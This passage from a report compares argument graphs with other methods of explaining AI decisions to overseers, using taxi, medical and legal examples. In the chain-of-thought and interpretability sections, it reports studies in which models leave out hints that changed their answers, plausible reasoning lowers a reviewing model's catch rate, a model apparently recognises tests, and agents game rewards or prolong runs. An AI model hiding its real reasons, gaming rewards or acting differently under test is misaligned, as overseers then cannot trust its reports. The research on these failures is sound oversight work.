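- **The Shapley value**, which comes from game theory, averages an argument's effect over every order in which the arguments could be added. Adding b first lowers a by 0.25, and adding it after c lowers a by 0.375, for an average of −0.3125. Adding c first has no effect, and adding it after b lowers a by 0.125, for an average of −0.0625.

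| Measure | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | −0.375 | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| Gradient | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Shapley value | −0.3125 | −0.0625 | −0.375 |

An overseer would thus conclude that b matters three times as much as c, just as much, or five times as much, depending on the method. Only the Shapley values add up to the actual change of −0.375, but they take the most computation because they cover every combination of arguments. With 20 arguments besides the conclusion, there are over a million combinations.

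An argument can even count as helpful on one measure and harmful on another. In another example, an argument e supports three others, each with a base score of 0. One of the three supports the conclusion and two attack it. If the conclusion has a base score of 0.5 and e has a score of x, the conclusion's final strength is 0.5 × (1 − x + x²). At x = 0.8 this is 0.42. Removing e would restore the conclusion to 0.5, so its removal contribution is −0.08, but its gradient is +0.3.

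Suppose the overseer sees −0.08, infers that e counts against the conclusion, and lowers e's score to 0.7. The conclusion's score then falls to 0.395. To raise it above 0.42, she would have to lower e's score below 0.2. The contestability guarantees described earlier don't prevent this, because e has several paths to the conclusion.

Removal and the gradient can also miss every reason for a result. If two attackers each have a strength of 1, they reduce the conclusion from 0.5 to 0. Either attacker is enough on its own, so deleting one or slightly changing its strength has no effect. Both measures therefore give each attacker a contribution of zero, while the Shapley value gives each −0.25. A display that ranked arguments by removal or gradient would hide both grounds for such a refusal, as the causal graphs described earlier do.

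Kampik and colleagues prove that none of the measures of an argument's importance they study has all the properties one might want, and they recommend choosing a measure according to its use. Removal suits an overseer who wants to know what would happen if she struck out an argument, while the gradient suits one who wants to know whether a small error in a score matters. If a display labels the numbers only as "importance", she can't tell from the label which measure was used.

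### Counterfactual and contrastive explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different result. In the building example, an overseer might ask what would raise the conclusion from 0.125 to 0.25. Lowering the base score of either b or c from 0.5 to 0 would do it, as would lowering both to about 0.29, since 0.5 × 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.25. If she knows that the second meter is reliable, setting c to 0 is simple but useless to her. The same calculations can guide an actual change to the graph, with the risks described in the previous section.

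People who question a decision often want to know why it was chosen over an alternative. A patient who asks why a doctor recommends antiviral drugs, for example, may want to know why the doctor didn't choose antibiotics. In *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026) answer such questions by calculating how much an argument contributes to each option and subtracting one contribution from the other.

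In their introductory example, a classifier identifies an animal as a zebra. Having stripes supports "zebra" and attacks "horse", while being a herbivore supports both. All base scores are 0.5, which gives "zebra" a strength of 0.875 and "horse" a strength of 0.5. The table shows each argument's contribution, measured by how much the strength changes when that argument is removed.

| Argument | To "zebra" | To "horse" | To "zebra" over "horse" |
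|---|---|---|---|
| stripes | 0.125 | −0.25 | 0.375 |
| herbivore | 0.125 | 0.25 | −0.125 |

An explanation of "zebra" alone would weight the two features equally. The contrastive explanation shows that the stripes are the reason for preferring "zebra" to "horse", and that being a herbivore slightly favours "horse".

Yin and colleagues then used the method to look for racial bias in a small neural network. They took records of 5,278 African-American and Caucasian defendants from COMPAS, a dataset of reoffending risk ratings, and planted a bias by raising the ratings of many African-American defendants. They trained a network on the altered data, translated the network into a weighted graph, and used the gradient to measure contributions.

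The network rated one African-American defendant as medium risk, but rated him as low risk when only his race was changed. Race had the smallest contribution of the eight inputs (−0.0175) in the explanation of why he was rated medium, but the largest (0.2764) in the explanation of why he was rated medium rather than low. Across 141 similar cases, the average rank of race rose from 5.16 in the first type of explanation to 2.62 in the second, where 1 is the most important.

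This is good evidence that an explanation of a single outcome can hide a decisive input. It is weaker evidence that contrastive explanations detect bias, because Yin and colleagues chose the 141 cases by changing each defendant's race and checking whether the rating fell to "low", which had already revealed the bias. They did not report how often race ranks highly when it makes no difference to the rating, so an auditor cannot judge the risk of false alarms. They left tests with users to future work.

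### Do people accept what the semantics accepts?

All these methods assume that once people see the right arguments, they will weigh them roughly as the formal rule does. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested this for the simplest kind of defence. Participants read an argument, then an attack on it, then an attack on the attacker. One set went as follows:

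- A: The battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt.
- B: The battery has just been changed today, so it is working.
- C: The garage was closed today, so the battery has not been changed.

After each step, participants rated their confidence in A's conclusion on a seven-point scale. Under grounded semantics, C defeats B and A is fully accepted again. Participants' confidence fell after B and rose after C, but did not return to its original level.

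The original experiment had only 20 participants. Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, repeated it online with 130 volunteers, 103 of whom finished. The average rating was 5.61 for A alone and 5.21 after the attack and the defence. In a second experiment, participants saw all three arguments at once and gave an average rating of 5.12, not significantly different from 5.21. In a third, they first read the general rules behind the arguments, such as that a car will halt if its battery isn't working. Their ratings were higher throughout, but confidence still didn't fully recover.

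The partial recovery looks more like DF-QuAD than grounded semantics. In the building example from the first section, the defended argument also ended below its starting score. But Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues warn against treating their result as support for formulas like DF-QuAD. Since "the battery is working" and "the battery is not working" contradict each other, some participants may have thought that A and B attacked each other. They would then have been judging a different graph from the one the researchers drew, and A might not be fully acceptable in that graph. Participants also always saw A first, and may have drawn on their own knowledge of cars.

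They also question what such experiments could establish about a formal rule, since people often reason poorly with probabilities and nobody rejects probability theory for that reason. But the mismatch between the rule and people's judgments matters for oversight whichever is right. If a system reports that a defended argument stands in full, an overseer may still feel that the attack weakened it, so she needs to know that the rule gave the attack no weight.

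Cramer and Guillaume tested more complicated cases, using twelve graphs of three to eight arguments. Participants saw each graph along with arguments in ordinary language, set in a fictional scenario. Grounded semantics and CF2 semantics predicted their judgements best. CF2 breaks a graph into its cycles and resolves them one group at a time. Some participants used a simpler strategy that grounded semantics predicted very well.

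This is somewhat reassuring for systems such as AJAR and π-NoCCHIO, which rely on the grounded extension, because it suggests that people who see the attacks will often reach the same verdict as the program. It does not show that the verdict is right, because the participants and the program both accepted the graph without checking it.

### Does drawing the graph help?

*Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* (Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic, 2022) reports an experiment with 98 master's students in Belgrade who had no background in computer science or argumentation theory. After a short tutorial, 57 saw arguments as text with a graph, and 41 saw only the text. In 16 tasks with two to four arguments each, the students rated every argument from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong). The researchers checked whether the ratings followed principles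 that theorists have proposed for weighing arguments.

| Principle | Text only | Text and graph | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding unconnected arguments does not change how the others compare | 73% | 89% | 0.81 |
| Arguments in equivalent positions in one graph get equal ratings | 72% | 91% | 1.19 |
| Graphs of the same shape get the same pattern of ratings | 25% | 64% | 1.37 |
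| An unattacked argument is stronger than an attacked one | 47% | 73% | 0.88 |
| An unattacked argument is "very strong" | 39% | 57% | 0.70 |

Cohen's d measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. Simple graphs produced large gains. The group that had them did better on all 44 items, and the difference was statistically significant on 27.

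But people scored higher if they followed the structure and ignored the content. In a task about tennis, one argument is that the players' association should give young players more money because sponsors have too much influence. No other argument attacks it, so under the last principle even someone who thinks it is wrong must rate it "very strong". Vesic and colleagues themselves suspect this principle is too demanding.

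Showing an overseer a drawing of an AI system's argument graph could be harmful. An argument in the graph may be unattacked only because nobody thought of the objection. If the drawing makes people more willing to give unattacked arguments the highest rating, it could also make them less likely to notice a false one. The experiment didn't measure whether participants spotted false arguments, so it can't settle this.

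The students also had some trouble connecting text to graphs. In the control questions after the tutorial, they had to pick which of three graphs matched a short text, and about 75% of them chose correctly. The researchers supplied the graphs for the main tasks, so the students never had to detect a wrong or missing arrow.

A later study, *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles*, only partly replicated the benefit of graphs. The benefit did not extend to newly added principles, including simple reinstatement, the principle behind the defended argument about Alex's car. This exception is important because many of the verdicts described so far depend on one argument defending another. In the same study, a short tutorial improved performance on several principles, and people who were not shown a graph did better after drawing one themselves. An overseer may therefore benefit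 from brief training as well as a diagram.

### Evidence without a recommendation

The usual design gives a person a recommendation and then the reasons for it. Tim Miller proposed an alternative called Evaluative AI, in which the system presents several options with the evidence for and against each, and the person decides. The aim is to avoid fixation, where people follow or dismiss a recommendation without thinking through the alternatives.

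Argument graphs suit this approach because they already record reasons on both sides. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose representing both options and evidence as arguments in a weighted graph. In their medical example, symptoms and test results support or attack diagnoses, which in turn support or attack treatments. A diagnosis such as asthma is therefore both a hypothesis about the symptoms and evidence about the treatment. An earlier version of Evaluative AI used Weight of Evidence, which scores how strongly each piece of evidence favours or opposes each hypothesis. The graph adds links between hypotheses, so a doctor can follow the reasoning from a cough to a drug and dispute any step.

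In the example, if every base score is 0.5 and every arrow has full weight, antiviral drugs and antibiotics each have a strength of 0.40, and a bronchodilator has 0.31. The doctor would see a tie between the first two and have to look at the evidence to choose.

The proposal has the system rank the options, which is in some tension with the original aim. Yin and colleagues stress that the ranking expresses the system's preferences and is not a final decision. But if one treatment scored 0.45 and the others 0.35, a busy doctor might read the list as a recommendation. Showing the evidence first and the scores only on request might reduce this risk, but this would need testing.

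Rankings can also be too sensitive to small changes in the evidence. Yin and colleagues want rankings to avoid large reversals when the evidence changes slightly, but say it is unclear whether existing formulas ensure this. In the medical example, a slight change to one symptom's score could break the tie, so the doctor would see a leading option even though the evidence had barely changed. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not report a test with doctors or other users.

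### Understanding, trust and catching errors

A person can understand a graph and still accept a false conclusion. In the London example, someone might follow how E defends the choice of student accommodation, trust the result, and never check what the hotels charge. Tests should therefore measure separately whether people understand a graph, whether they trust its conclusion, and whether they catch its errors.

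The experiments with students in Belgrade mainly measured understanding, in the limited sense of whether students rated arguments according to their positions in a graph. Cramer and Guillaume's study measured something similar for larger graphs. The car-battery experiments measured confidence in a conclusion, which is related to trust. But researchers supplied the arguments, so the results don't show how far people would trust an AI system that produced them. Chaput suggests that lay users could read AJAR's graphs, but even their understanding of the graphs remains untested.

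None of these experiments measured how well people catch errors. The questions that Vasileiou and colleagues say new evaluations need to answer include how easily people can find and correct a mistake in a graph, and whether a person and an AI system together make fewer errors than either would alone.

A direct test would give people cases in which the system's advice is sometimes wrong because of a false argument or a missing attack. One group would see only the recommendation, another the recommendation with its graph, and another the evidence for and against each option with no recommendation. The researchers would need to count how often people accept wrong advice separately from how often they reject right advice, because a display that only made people more suspicious would reduce the first mistake and increase the second, and a single accuracy score could hide this.

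## How do argument graphs compare with other explanation methods?

Argument graphs and other explanation methods differ in what they explain, whether the explanation is tied to what caused the output, what an overseer can check or change, and how much work they take to build. We can compare them using a single decision from the earlier example, in which the self-driving taxi stops on the road to pick up a customer although there is a car park nearby.

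The taxi's argument graph explains the verdict of −1 by showing that the car park defeats the taxi exception to the ban on stopping. The explanation is faithful to the score and contestable, but someone had to write the norm, its exceptions and their conditions. To learn why the taxi stopped, the overseer needs a method that examines the taxi's policy.

### Which inputs mattered?

SHAP, which the sepsis study compared with its debaters, is a feature attribution method. It bases each input's share of the credit on the Shapley values described in the previous section. LIME, another such method, makes many small changes to the inputs, records the outputs, and fits a simple formula that approximates the model near this one case. Either method might show that the waiting customer counted strongly towards stopping and the traffic slightly against it. Both are easy to apply because engineers can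 run them on almost any model without looking inside it.

The shares leave out how the inputs work together. For example, we can apply Shapley values to the taxi's judge, starting from a private car that stops with no car park nearby, which scores −1. If we first change the vehicle to a taxi, the score rises by 1, and adding the car park then lowers it by 1. In the opposite order, neither change affects the score. The averages are +0.5 for being a taxi and −0.5 for the car park.

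A cruder judge that always added 0.5 for a taxi and subtracted 0.5 for a car park would produce the same shares. But a private car beside a car park scores −1 with the first judge and −1.5 with the second. So the overseer can't learn from the shares that the car park matters only because it cancels the taxi's exception. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) reaches a related result for forecasting models. No method that gives each input a single overall score can meet both of the paper's conditions for recovering how a model's inputs and outputs depend on each other.

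Saliency maps apply the same idea to images by highlighting the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. If the taxi uses a camera, the map might highlight a person at the kerb. An overseer would notice if it highlighted a person on an advertising poster instead. But the map shows only where the influential pixels are, not what the network inferred from them. Some maps also depend little on what the network has learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and found that certain saliency methods still produced similar maps.

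A counterfactual explanation of the stop might be that the taxi would have driven on if nobody had been waiting. The overseer can test this by running the policy on the altered state. But she has to distinguish the policy from the judge, because a fuller car park would have changed the judge's verdict, while the taxi might have stopped in either case.

### How much did each goal count?

Reward decomposition explains an agent's choice by its goals. Before training, the designer splits the reward into named parts, such as fares, time and violations. The agent learns a separate estimate for each part c, and its overall estimate for an action is the sum:

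Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a).

Van Seijen and colleagues introduced the design in 2017 to make learning more efficient. Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed it as an explanation method in 2019, according to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022).

Suppose the taxi had learned with a penalty of 30 per violation, the design that Alcaraz warns against. Its estimates might be:

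| Part of the reward | Stop on the road | Drive on at 50 km/h | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fares | 105 | 70 | +35 |
| Time | −5 | −10 | +5 |
| Violations | −30 | 0 | −30 |
| Total | 70 | 60 | +10 |

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the last column a reward difference explanation. A minimal sufficient explanation shortens it to the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages. In this example, the fares alone are enough, because 35 is more than 30. The taxi stopped for the fares despite an expected norm violation.

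This account is faithful to the choice because the agent picks its action by comparing these totals. It does not explain why the stop counts as a violation, but the argument graph does, so the two methods complement each other. π-NoCCHIO's separate estimates of task reward and violations already form a two-part decomposition, although the agent ranks the parts instead of adding them. AJAR's reward would also decompose into its four scores if it were their mean, but not if it were their minimum, because a minimum is not a sum.

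The estimates do not explain why the agent expects a higher fare from stopping. Another survey, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), concludes that such explanations may help laypeople understand how an agent's objectives influence its decisions, but that people need further steps before they can act on the explanations.

### How far does written reasoning reflect the computation?

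If a language model controlled the taxi, its chain of thought would be easy to obtain and read. The model might write that the customer is waiting and the road is clear, so stopping is safe. But it may have stopped for another reason.

Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. The exact figures also depend on how mentions are detected, as three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases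 gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Many models write private reasoning before a visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The model acknowledged the hint only in its private reasoning in 55.4% of them, and in neither place in 11.8%. An overseer who reads only the final answer would miss the hint's influence in about two-thirds of these cases.

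Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can be incomplete without being unfaithful. They replaced each chain that failed the hint test with three dots. The answer changed in up to 60% of cases for one model and type of hint, so the text had mattered even though it left out the hint. When they drew 16 chains per question from another model, the chance that at least one mentioned a professor's suggestion rose to nearly 90%. Extra chains made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or visual markers.

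Their objection is right about what the hint test measures, but it is less reassuring to an overseer, who usually reads one chain and needs to know what changed the answer.

Another test changes the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct reasoning chains written by Gemma 2 9B, corrupted one step, removed the steps after it and made the model continue. The corrupted step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems. The answer therefore depended more on the written reasoning in tasks that were harder for the model. A low figure could mean that the model ignored the text or that it corrected the error. Jia and Mu could not reliably separate these two cases, because the split depended heavily on the instructions they gave to the model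 that sorted the results.

Even when a model's written reasoning affects its answer, a reader may not be able to tell which steps matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model 50 times from each step of its reasoning and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two self-checks looked alike, but one had no effect and the other raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. For a small Qwen model, only 1.8% of steps changed this probability substantially. The best language model they asked to find those steps without training for the task scored one ninth of the highest score that the noise in the data allowed.

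The other 98% of steps may still matter. A step can be logically necessary and have no effect on this measure, because the model would almost certainly have written it anyway. But an overseer who wants to dispute a chain of thought has to guess which sentence to challenge, whereas in an argument graph she can delete a node and compute the effect. She can also correct a language model in words, but Dejl and colleagues note that whether the correction works then depends on the model's opaque internal mechanisms.

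According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra review records of GPT-6 Astra's violations in a simulation. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the result, and the reasoning helped reviewers in other tests. Still, the result shows that a plausible rationale can make oversight worse.

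The second concern is that strong models can do a lot of reasoning without writing it down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that GPT-6 Astra, with no written reasoning, completes half of the tasks that take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes. Deciding to stop a taxi takes a person far less time than that.

### What can circuit-level methods recover?

Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal activity to try to avoid relying on the model's own account. They look for features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a concept, and for circuits, which are the connections through which features affect one another. For the taxi, they might produce a diagram in which "person at the kerb" activates "customer", which activates "stop".

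*Circuit Tracing* describes how Anthropic draws such diagrams for language models. Researchers train a more readable replacement for part of the model and trace which of its features influenced the output for one prompt. In Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

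That experiment is strong evidence that the Texas step was part of the cause, and better evidence than a match between the written reasoning and the internal activity. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the concepts active during written reasoning with those behind a direct answer, then removed the shared ones. This lowered the probability of the answer by very different amounts depending on the layer, and they concluded that overlap alone can't establish faithfulness.

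However, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they recovered just a small fraction of the mechanisms. Their diagrams include "error nodes" for activity that the replacement fails to reproduce and that nobody can interpret. The diagrams also take as given the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words.

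These diagrams look like weighted argument graphs, with nodes that promote or suppress one another, but they serve a different purpose. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that such a diagram records how strongly one part influenced another, and that computing the model's output from it requires the original model. Anyone can recompute an argument graph's verdict from the graph alone. A circuit diagram could still help the overseer find out why the taxi stopped, and suppressing the "customer" feature would test that explanation, but neither would establish whether taxis may stop there.

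Another approach translates a model's internal activity into sentences. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports on an audit in which Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the translations suggested more than 5% of the time that the model recognized a test, but in most of these evaluations its written reasoning hardly ever mentioned this. The translator learned to write text that a second program could use to rebuild the original activity, so its sentences are evidence about the model's computation but may be wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly warns that methods for examining a model's internals may capture only part of what it computes.

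### Adding up points or cancelling reasons

Scoring rubrics are the method most similar to argument graphs in current AI training. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, and a language model checks which criteria an answer meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfall criteria, the last of which cover common mistakes. People can inspect the reasons behind a reward, as they can with AJAR's graphs.

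*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula. The reward is the total weight of the desirable criteria that the answer meets and the undesirable ones that it avoids, divided by the total weight of all criteria. A rubric for stopping on the road could have three criteria:

- The vehicle stopped on the road (undesirable, weight 3).
- It is a taxi picking up a customer (desirable, weight 2).
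- A car park with free spaces is nearby (undesirable, weight 1).

A taxi that stops with no car park nearby meets the second criterion and avoids the third, so it scores (2 + 1)/6 = 0.5. The table compares the rubric with the argument graph.

| Vehicle that stopped | Car park nearby | Rubric | Argument graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | no | 0.50 | 0 (no violation) |
| Taxi | yes | 0.33 | −1 |
| Private car | no | 0.17 | −1 |
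| Private car | yes | 0 | −1 |

In the rubric, a nearby car park lowers every vehicle's score by 1/6. In the graph, it lowers the taxi's score by a full point, because it removes the taxi's exception, and leaves the private car's score unchanged, because that car had no exception. No choice of weights can reproduce this, since each criterion in a sum counts the same whatever the others are. A cut-off at 0.4 would give the right verdict in all four cases, but training uses the score itself, so the taxi beside the car park would still get a higher score than the private car for an equally clear violation.

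A designer could instead write a single criterion, "the vehicle stopped without a valid exception". The reward would be right whenever the language model applied the criterion correctly, but the overseer couldn't follow the reasoning about exceptions because it would take place inside the model.

Some rubrics do more than add up scores. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the final answer and all other criteria, so it works like an attack on the rest of the rubric. Under the published rule, no other criterion can cancel the pitfall in turn, whereas in the taxi's graph, an argument that the car park is closed could cancel an attacking argument.

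Adding scores works better when criteria are independent, for instance when a medical answer should be accurate, complete and clear. AJAR in effect does both, because its judges decide which arguments defeat others and then count those left undefeated. Rubrics are also easier to produce at scale. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several language models propose criteria for each question and merges their lists. It also separates criteria that a program can check exactly from those that need a language model's judgement. This distinction would be just as useful for the conditions in an argument graph.

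| Method | What it explains | Tied to the cause? | What an overseer can check or change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument graph used by a judge | a verdict or reward | yes for the verdict, no for the policy's choice | dispute an argument or attack and recompute | people write the arguments and attacks |
| SHAP and LIME | which inputs moved an output | partly, from the outside | look for inputs that should not matter | low |
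| Saliency map | which parts of an image moved an output | partly, and some methods fail basic tests | look for the wrong object | low |
| Counterfactual | what change would alter an output | yes, for that change | rerun the model with the change | low to moderate |
| Reward decomposition | a policy's choice, by goal | yes, if the agent compares these estimates | see trade-offs, then change the reward and retrain | designer splits the reward before training |
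| Chain of thought | the model's stated reasons | varies with the model and task | read it and reply, with no guaranteed effect | almost none |
| Circuit tracing | part of the internal computation | partly, and needs testing by intervention | suppress a feature and observe the output | very high |
| Scoring rubric | a reward | yes for the reward | check each criterion and change its weight | low if models write the criteria |

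Graphs extracted from a trained network belong with circuit methods in this comparison because their value depends on how well they match the network.

### What the law requires

European law gives some people a right to an explanation, but it does not prescribe a method. A bank that uses AI to refuse a loan is a clearer example than the taxi, because the EU AI Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. The Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to separate vehicle legislation.

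Three articles of the Act matter most. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 86 lets people seriously affected by a decision ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the decision's main elements. It excludes critical infrastructure, so it would not cover a system that controls the power grid.

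Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The earlier date applies to listed uses such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI in regulated products. Article 86 depends on the list of high-risk uses, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

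Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows them on the basis of a contract or consent, the person affected can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 entitle her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman whom a phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that this information means the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but giving her a complex formula is not.

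In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) argue that argumentation suits these duties best because its explanations are understandable and open to challenge. They hold that explanations based on rules or similar cases can't be challenged and so don't meet the law's requirements.

The legal texts support the first part of this argument better than the second. If a bank computes its decision from an argument graph, a refused applicant can point to the argument she disputes, and an employee can correct it and recompute the result. That fits Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act well. But the applicant's legal right is to contest the decision, and she can do that with any explanation that shows her what to dispute. Lawyers often challenge rules and precedents, and the Court's ruling does not rule out a simple counterfactual.

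The requirement to describe what the bank actually did also rules out post-hoc argument graphs whose reasons played no part in the refusal. Even a faithful graph would not fully satisfy Article 86, because the applicant may also ask what role the system played, for example whether an employee reviewed its output or simply approved it.

Prajescu and Confalonieri support their case with worked examples, but they do not test whether applicants or judges understood the explanations. In one example, they reach the wrong outcome. A publisher, Hero, claims that a blogger, Bob, unlawfully used extracts from a book, and Bob claims that his use was lawful. They apply preferred semantics and find for Hero. However, Bob's argument that he named the book and its author attacks Hero's claim, and nothing in the graph attacks that argument, so Hero's claim fails. Bob's claim also fails, because Hero's argument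 about economic competition attacks it and survives. A court would then have to fall back on the burden of proof, which would usually favour Bob.

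## What does such a justification establish, and what does it leave unproved?

Anyone who has the graph of the dispute between Hero and Bob can find Prajescu and Confalonieri's mistake by calculating the answer from it. Every argument graph mainly establishes that the verdict follows from the given facts, arguments, attacks, weights and semantics, which anyone can check by recomputing it. The calculation does not show that the facts are true, that the list of arguments is complete, or that the attacks are reasonable.

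If a system reached its decision by another method, the overseer also needs evidence that the argument graph matches that method. *Reasoning Alignment for Agentic AI* (Rienstra, van der Torre and Yu, 2025) describes such a match by comparing two routes from the same input to an output, one through the original method and one through the graph. The match is exact if both routes always give the same output. It is partial if, for example, the graph yields only correct conclusions but misses some, and approximate if the outputs differ by a measurable amount.

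Formal argumentation can provably reproduce the exact results of one cautious method of revising beliefs. Suppose a taxi's records contain two beliefs, that a car park is open and that it has free spaces, and then a reliable report arrives that the two are not both true. The method finds the largest sets of old beliefs that fit the report, {open} and {free spaces}, and keeps only what they share. They share nothing, so it drops both beliefs and keeps the report. The corresponding argument graph has two stable extensions, one containing "open" and the report, the other "free spaces" and the report. They share only the report, so the result is the same.

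Even this proof shows only that the two routes reach the same conclusions, not that they take the same steps. The evidence is weaker still for policies learned by trial and error. Alcaraz states that π-NoCCHIO gives no formal guarantees about the agent's behaviour.

### What happens when an input is wrong?

In the earlier taxi example, the taxi scores −1 for stopping on the road because a nearby car park defeats its exception to the ban. Each of these changes would raise the score to 0:

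| What was wrong | Correction |
|---|---|
| a fact | the count of free spaces was an hour old, and the car park is full |
| the list of arguments | the car park's entrance is closed, which defeats the argument that there is parking nearby |
| an attack | a nearby car park should not cancel the exception for a customer who can't walk that far |

Errors in the facts accumulate. If a verdict depends on five facts, and the system reads each correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, it reads all five correctly only about 90% of the time. In the taxi experiments, the simulator supplied the facts directly, but Alcaraz describes extracting them from raw observations as a long-standing problem in AI. The judges may also have a limited view, as LAJIMA's do.

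Omissions are harder to find than false facts because there is no entry to check. Suppose someone adds the argument about the closed entrance, and the score rises to 0. Someone else then points out that an attendant is letting cars in through another gate, and the score returns to −1. Unlike an additional true premise in an ordinary mathematical proof, an additional true argument in an argument graph can overturn the conclusion. A correct calculation is therefore no evidence that the graph is complete.

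Sukovic and Radanovic require the evidence in their debates to be sufficient that further information about the situation would not change the judge's verdict. An overseer can apply the same test to a graph by looking for recorded facts that no argument uses, such as the customer's request to stop, and asking whether they matter. This will not reveal considerations that nobody recorded.

The choice of semantics can also change the result, even when every fact and argument is right. Suppose a taxi is speeding, and a phone call supports the argument that its passenger has a medical emergency, while a health sensor supports the argument that the passenger does not. These arguments attack each other, and the emergency argument also attacks the speeding ban. The grounded extension is empty, but there are two preferred extensions, one containing only the emergency argument and the other containing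 the sensor argument and the ban.

| When does the ban apply? | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| if it is in the grounded extension | it does not apply | 0 |
| if it is in every preferred extension | it does not apply | 0 |
| if it is in at least one preferred extension | it applies | −1 |

All three calculations are correct. They differ in who benefits from an unresolved dispute, and the graph contains no argument about who should. π-NoCCHIO would first try to break the tie using its ranking of stakeholders, but that ranking would also need a defence.

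In a weighted graph, a small disagreement about one score can have the same effect if the claim's strength is close to the cut-off, as in the earlier example with four supporters and four attackers.

### Why this number?

For training, the system must also convert the accepted arguments into a reward, and the graph does not justify how it does so. Chaput's five scoring functions gave rewards from 0.25 to 2 for the same accepted arguments. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* presents LAJIMA's formula as one of many possible methods.

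A conversion can rank every step correctly and still encourage the wrong behaviour. Suppose one scale gives an agent 1 point for each step that complies with a norm and 0 for each violation, while another gives 0 for compliance and −1 for a violation. The scales differ by 1 at every step. On the first, an agent that finishes its task in 10 compliant steps gets 10 points, and one that takes 50 compliant steps gets 50. On the second, both get 0. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, warn that rewards for compliance can lead agents to prolong a run in this way, and use penalties for violations instead.

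The size of the penalties also matters. Neufeld and colleagues trained agents to play Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets and can sometimes eat ghosts for extra points. In one version, a norm required the agent to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, and a lower-priority norm forbade it to eat orange ghosts but not blue ones. They tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000 points and chose the best using a formula in which b sets how much more the higher-priority norm counts. Raising b improved compliance with the higher-priority norm slightly but made compliance with the other much worse.

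An absolute priority is not a safe default. If avoiding collisions always comes first, a self-driving car should never leave its garage, because every journey carries some risk. An argument graph could justify each verdict about collisions without containing any argument for or against keeping the car at home.

### From a justified reward to the agent's action

An overseer who sees a trained agent act as its graph recommends might draw any of three conclusions, and each needs different evidence.

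| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The reward was justified. | a recomputed verdict, checked inputs, and a defence of the conversion into a number |
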